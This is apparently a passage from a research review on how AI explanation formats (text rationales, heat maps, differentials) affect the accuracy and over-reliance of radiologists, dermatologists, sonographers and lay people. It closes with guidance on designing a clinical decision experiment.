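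The study randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. The diagnosis-only format gave a single best guess with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The step-by-step format set out the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

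| Group | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy | Difference from no AI (95% interval) | Followed the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | about 60–68% | – | – |
| Diagnosis only | 75% | about 65–73% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for all five | about 63–70% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
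| Step-by-step | 80% | about 73–80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges for radiologists' accuracy were calculated for this report from the published differences. The step-by-step group followed at least 90.8% of the model's correct diagnoses, so they were right in at least about 73% of cases. The upper limit is 80% because the model alone did better than every group of radiologists.

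Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without AI. It also outperformed the diagnosis-only group by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the differential group by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

The figures for wrong advice support that conclusion only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the differential. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little or no reasoning. When the model was right, they followed it 91–94% of the time, compared with 81–90% for those who saw only the diagnosis. The reasoning therefore seems to have made them more willing to accept correct advice, but there is no sign that it made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

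The model's own accuracy also differed between formats. It gave 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 when asked for step-by-step reasoning and 15 when asked for a diagnosis alone. The extra correct case could raise the accuracy of a radiologist who follows the advice by up to 5 percentage points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point lead. The first diagnosis in the differential was correct in only 13 cases, which put radiologists who saw that format at a larger disadvantage.

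Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of format from that of correctness in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with diagnosis only, but 20 cases are few for such an adjustment. Second, they compared the formats using only cases where the diagnosis and explanation were equally correct or incorrect in all three, and found no significant effect of the step-by-step format. Accuracy was 89.6% with diagnosis only, 95.8% with the differential and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning.

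Those percentages are consistent with a set of eight cases. Given the model's high accuracy, it was almost certainly right in all eight, so this comparison couldn't show whether any format helps radiologists reject wrong advice.

The differential had the most worrying result. In three of the seven cases where its first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was second on the list. Yet radiologists gave the wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was correct. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages doctors from thinking beyond it, which may be true but does not explain why they so often passed over the second item.

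### Text that clinicians preferred and trusted too much

An earlier experiment avoided mixing format with correctness by keeping the AI's predictions the same. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students each read 80 chest X-rays. For every X-ray, an image model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. The participants saw 20 suggestions with no explanation, 20 with a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, 20 with a text explanation, and 20 with both.

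Participants liked the text version best. About 78% ranked it first or second among the four formats, and it scored highest on all five qualities in the survey. They also judged the heat-map version 17% less accurate than the text version, although the two were equally accurate.

When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than with the combination. Text had an advantage when the suggestion was right but the explanation contained many errors, because participants still accepted the suggestion. Over all cases, the four formats did not differ significantly.

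Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the AI suggested a wrong finding, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it if they saw a relatively accurate text explanation than if they saw no explanation. A text can accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease, and raters who check only the facts would give such an explanation a high score.

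When the correctness of the explanation matched that of the advice, participants were 7.1 points more accurate with both text and a heat map than with text alone. The heat map may have helped them notice when the text described a part of the image that the model had hardly used.

These results come from a small language model that Kayser and colleagues trained on radiology reports, and current models write much better explanations. But better writing alone might not solve the problem, because more fluent text could also be more persuasive when it is wrong.

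Two newer studies of AI advice found a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), text explanations increased how often people followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on the AI but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to rely on it.

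*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite on questions from the US law school admission test. A language model's explanations raised participants' accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. Participants agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions, up from 62.5%, and answered correctly in 47.5% of cases where the AI was wrong, up from 27.5%. These rates imply that the AI was right 60% of the time in both conditions, so better predictions can't explain the gain. Participants also rated these explanations highest.

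The difference may be that a law school question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. A reader who doubts a step can check it against the passage. But someone who is unsure whether an X-ray shows fluid can't easily check a sentence that describes fluid, however clearly it is written.

### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

If checking an explanation requires medical knowledge, lay people should be misled more easily than doctors. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, *Nature Medicine* published the final version on August 4, 2026. The results below come from the preprint. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same main figures for the published study.

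In the first experiment, 623 lay people decided whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Participants received the AI's prediction and confidence, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a text explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The table shows how their accuracy changed in percentage points.

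| Format | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text was the most helpful explanation format when the AI was right and the most harmful when it was wrong. It came first overall because the AI was right 83% of the time. Compared with the prediction alone, text gained 4.8 points when the advice was correct and lost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects held, text would do worse than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

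In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the skin disease in 12 photographs without a list of options. This was much harder, and on their own they put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. A prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and a text explanation by 17.7. The 8.1-point difference was not significant, and its 95% interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 in favour of text. The study therefore gives no good evidence that text helps physicians more than a prediction alone, and only weak evidence that it helps them less.

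Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so even copying every wrong diagnosis could have lowered their accuracy by only about 11 points, assuming those cases were about as hard as the rest. The small change is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' interpretation that medical expertise protects against persuasive explanations. How often the physicians entered the AI's wrong diagnosis would measure their resistance more directly.

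Medical students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which supports the idea that expertise helps. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, and found more of them among the students. But this label also covers people who ignored the AI's wrong answer and gave a different wrong answer, which must be common on such a hard task.

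Text explanations had one clearer benefit for physicians, which was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague, even if the first diagnosis is no better.

Timing may matter too. With text explanations, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when participants saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones had little effect. Early advice influences clinicians more, so giving it early helps only if it is usually right.

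### Estimating the age of a fetus

Explanations can also help some clinicians and hinder others while leaving average performance much the same. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate gestational age from ultrasound images. Each assessed 65 images at each of three stages, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation compared parts of the scan with parts of earlier scans of known age.

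| Stage | Average error |
|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 23.5 days |
| With prediction | 15.7 days |
| With prediction and explanation | 14.3 days |
| Model alone | 9.4 days |

The prediction reduced the error by almost eight days. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). With only ten participants, a rough 95% interval from the published figures is wide, from about 4 days worse to 7 days better, so a useful effect is still possible. All participants also completed the stages in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the small improvement.

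Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a participant relied on the model when it was more accurate than they were, or did not rely on it when it was less accurate. Participants met this standard in 65.8% of estimates with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, again without a significant difference. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% when the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations.

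*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found a significant average benefit in a larger group, but the effect varied similarly between individuals. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

In the gestational age study, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance once explanations were available. Participants in that study and the radiologists in the format experiment would have done better by copying the model every time. Bokov and colleagues also describe two trials in which physicians working with AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. A more persuasive explanation may therefore improve decisions when the model is much more accurate than its users, but it can also persuade them to follow the model's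 mistakes. Bokov and colleagues cite a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

### Do higher ratings go with better decisions?

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured both ratings and behaviour among 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions on short cases before and after seeing a system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP values, or a result with SHAP values and a clinical explanation. SHAP calculates how much each input, such as a haemoglobin level, contributed to the prediction.

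The clinicians accepted the advice more when it included the clinical explanation. Acceptance was also correlated with trust, satisfaction and usability scores. So the ratings were related to behaviour, but greater acceptance improves a decision only if the advice is good. Acceptance scores would also rise if a clinician agreed to a needless transfusion because the explanation was well written.

A study in *Radiology* in August 2026 examined correct and incorrect advice separately. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that Jiyoung Song and a team at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers assess 100 chest imaging cases. GPT-5 suggested the right diagnosis in 76% of cases, working from radiologists' written descriptions, and GPT-4o did so in 27%, working from the images. The team scored the quality of the models' rationales and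 compared the scores with what readers did.

Higher-quality rationales lowered the odds that a reader would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but raised the odds that a reader would accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If readers would otherwise reject 20% of correct suggestions and accept 30% of wrong ones, these ratios would lower the first figure to about 16% and raise the second to about 42%. In one case, the model misdiagnosed a usually benign type of tumour as synovial sarcoma, a cancer, and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

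Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), but they still accepted some. This result agrees with the skin study's comparison of physicians and students, and it doesn't depend on a task in which physicians were almost always wrong.

Quality scores can also fail to predict how much correct advice helps. Three dermatologists scored the explanations in the skin study for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, lay people benefited more from low-scoring text than from low-scoring heat maps or similar images. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

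Users' ratings of helpfulness corresponded to their performance in one study but not in another. In the gestational age study, participants who found the explanations more helpful tended to improve more (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error). They gave these ratings only after the final stage, so the ratings could not have identified in advance who would benefit, and with ten people the correlation is imprecise. In the radiology experiment, perceived helpfulness was similar in all three AI groups even though accuracy differed. Each radiologist saw only one format and so could not compare it with the others, but a hospital that asked its radiologists whether the tool was helpful would have the same problem.

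Together, these studies confirm Kayser and colleagues' finding that people can prefer a text explanation that makes them more likely to accept wrong advice. The effect is clearest among people with less expertise, and it may depend on whether the reader can check the argument. None of the studies compared explanations from several reasoning architectures, so it is still unknown whether a debate between agents makes wrong answers more or less convincing.

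### When to run a decision experiment

Blinded ratings are most likely to predict a benefit when the system is nearly always right on the cases in question. The main problem then is that clinicians reject correct advice, and better-rated explanations seem to make this less common. Ratings are also more useful when clinicians can check every step of an explanation against the patient's record. For example, an explanation that attributes falling kidney function to a new drug is easy to check if the drug list shows when the patient started taking it.

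A team should test clinicians' decisions directly if the system makes a meaningful number of mistakes, if a mistake could seriously harm a patient, or if the intended users know less than the raters. The knee osteoarthritis system meets at least two of these conditions, because its pain predictions are uncertain and general practitioners might read explanations that rheumatologists had rated. If the triggered debate makes explanations more convincing, doctors could become more likely to accept misleading labels, such as "Concordant Severe" for a knee without pain, as well as good plans.

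For such an experiment, the kidney clinic could recruit the doctors who will use the system and have them diagnose each patient before they see any advice. It would then randomly assign an explanation from configuration A or B and record the doctor's final decision. As with ratings, cases where both configurations give the same answer would isolate the effect of the explanation.

The size of the experiment depends largely on how much of the advice is wrong. Suppose doctors reject 70% of wrong advice with configuration A and 60% with configuration B. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 350 decisions on wrong advice per configuration, even if the decisions are independent. If the system is wrong for one patient in five, this means about 1,750 decisions per configuration. Including more of the system's mistakes would reduce the total, but doctors who see too many may start to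 distrust all its advice. Kayser and colleagues compromised with 30% wrong advice.

The clinic can then put adoption and resistance into the formula for the change in accuracy, using the values of S and C from its own patients. It should also count the harms separately. If B leads doctors to correct ten minor errors but miss one case of treatable kidney failure, the change in accuracy is better with B, but the clinic may still have good reason to choose A.
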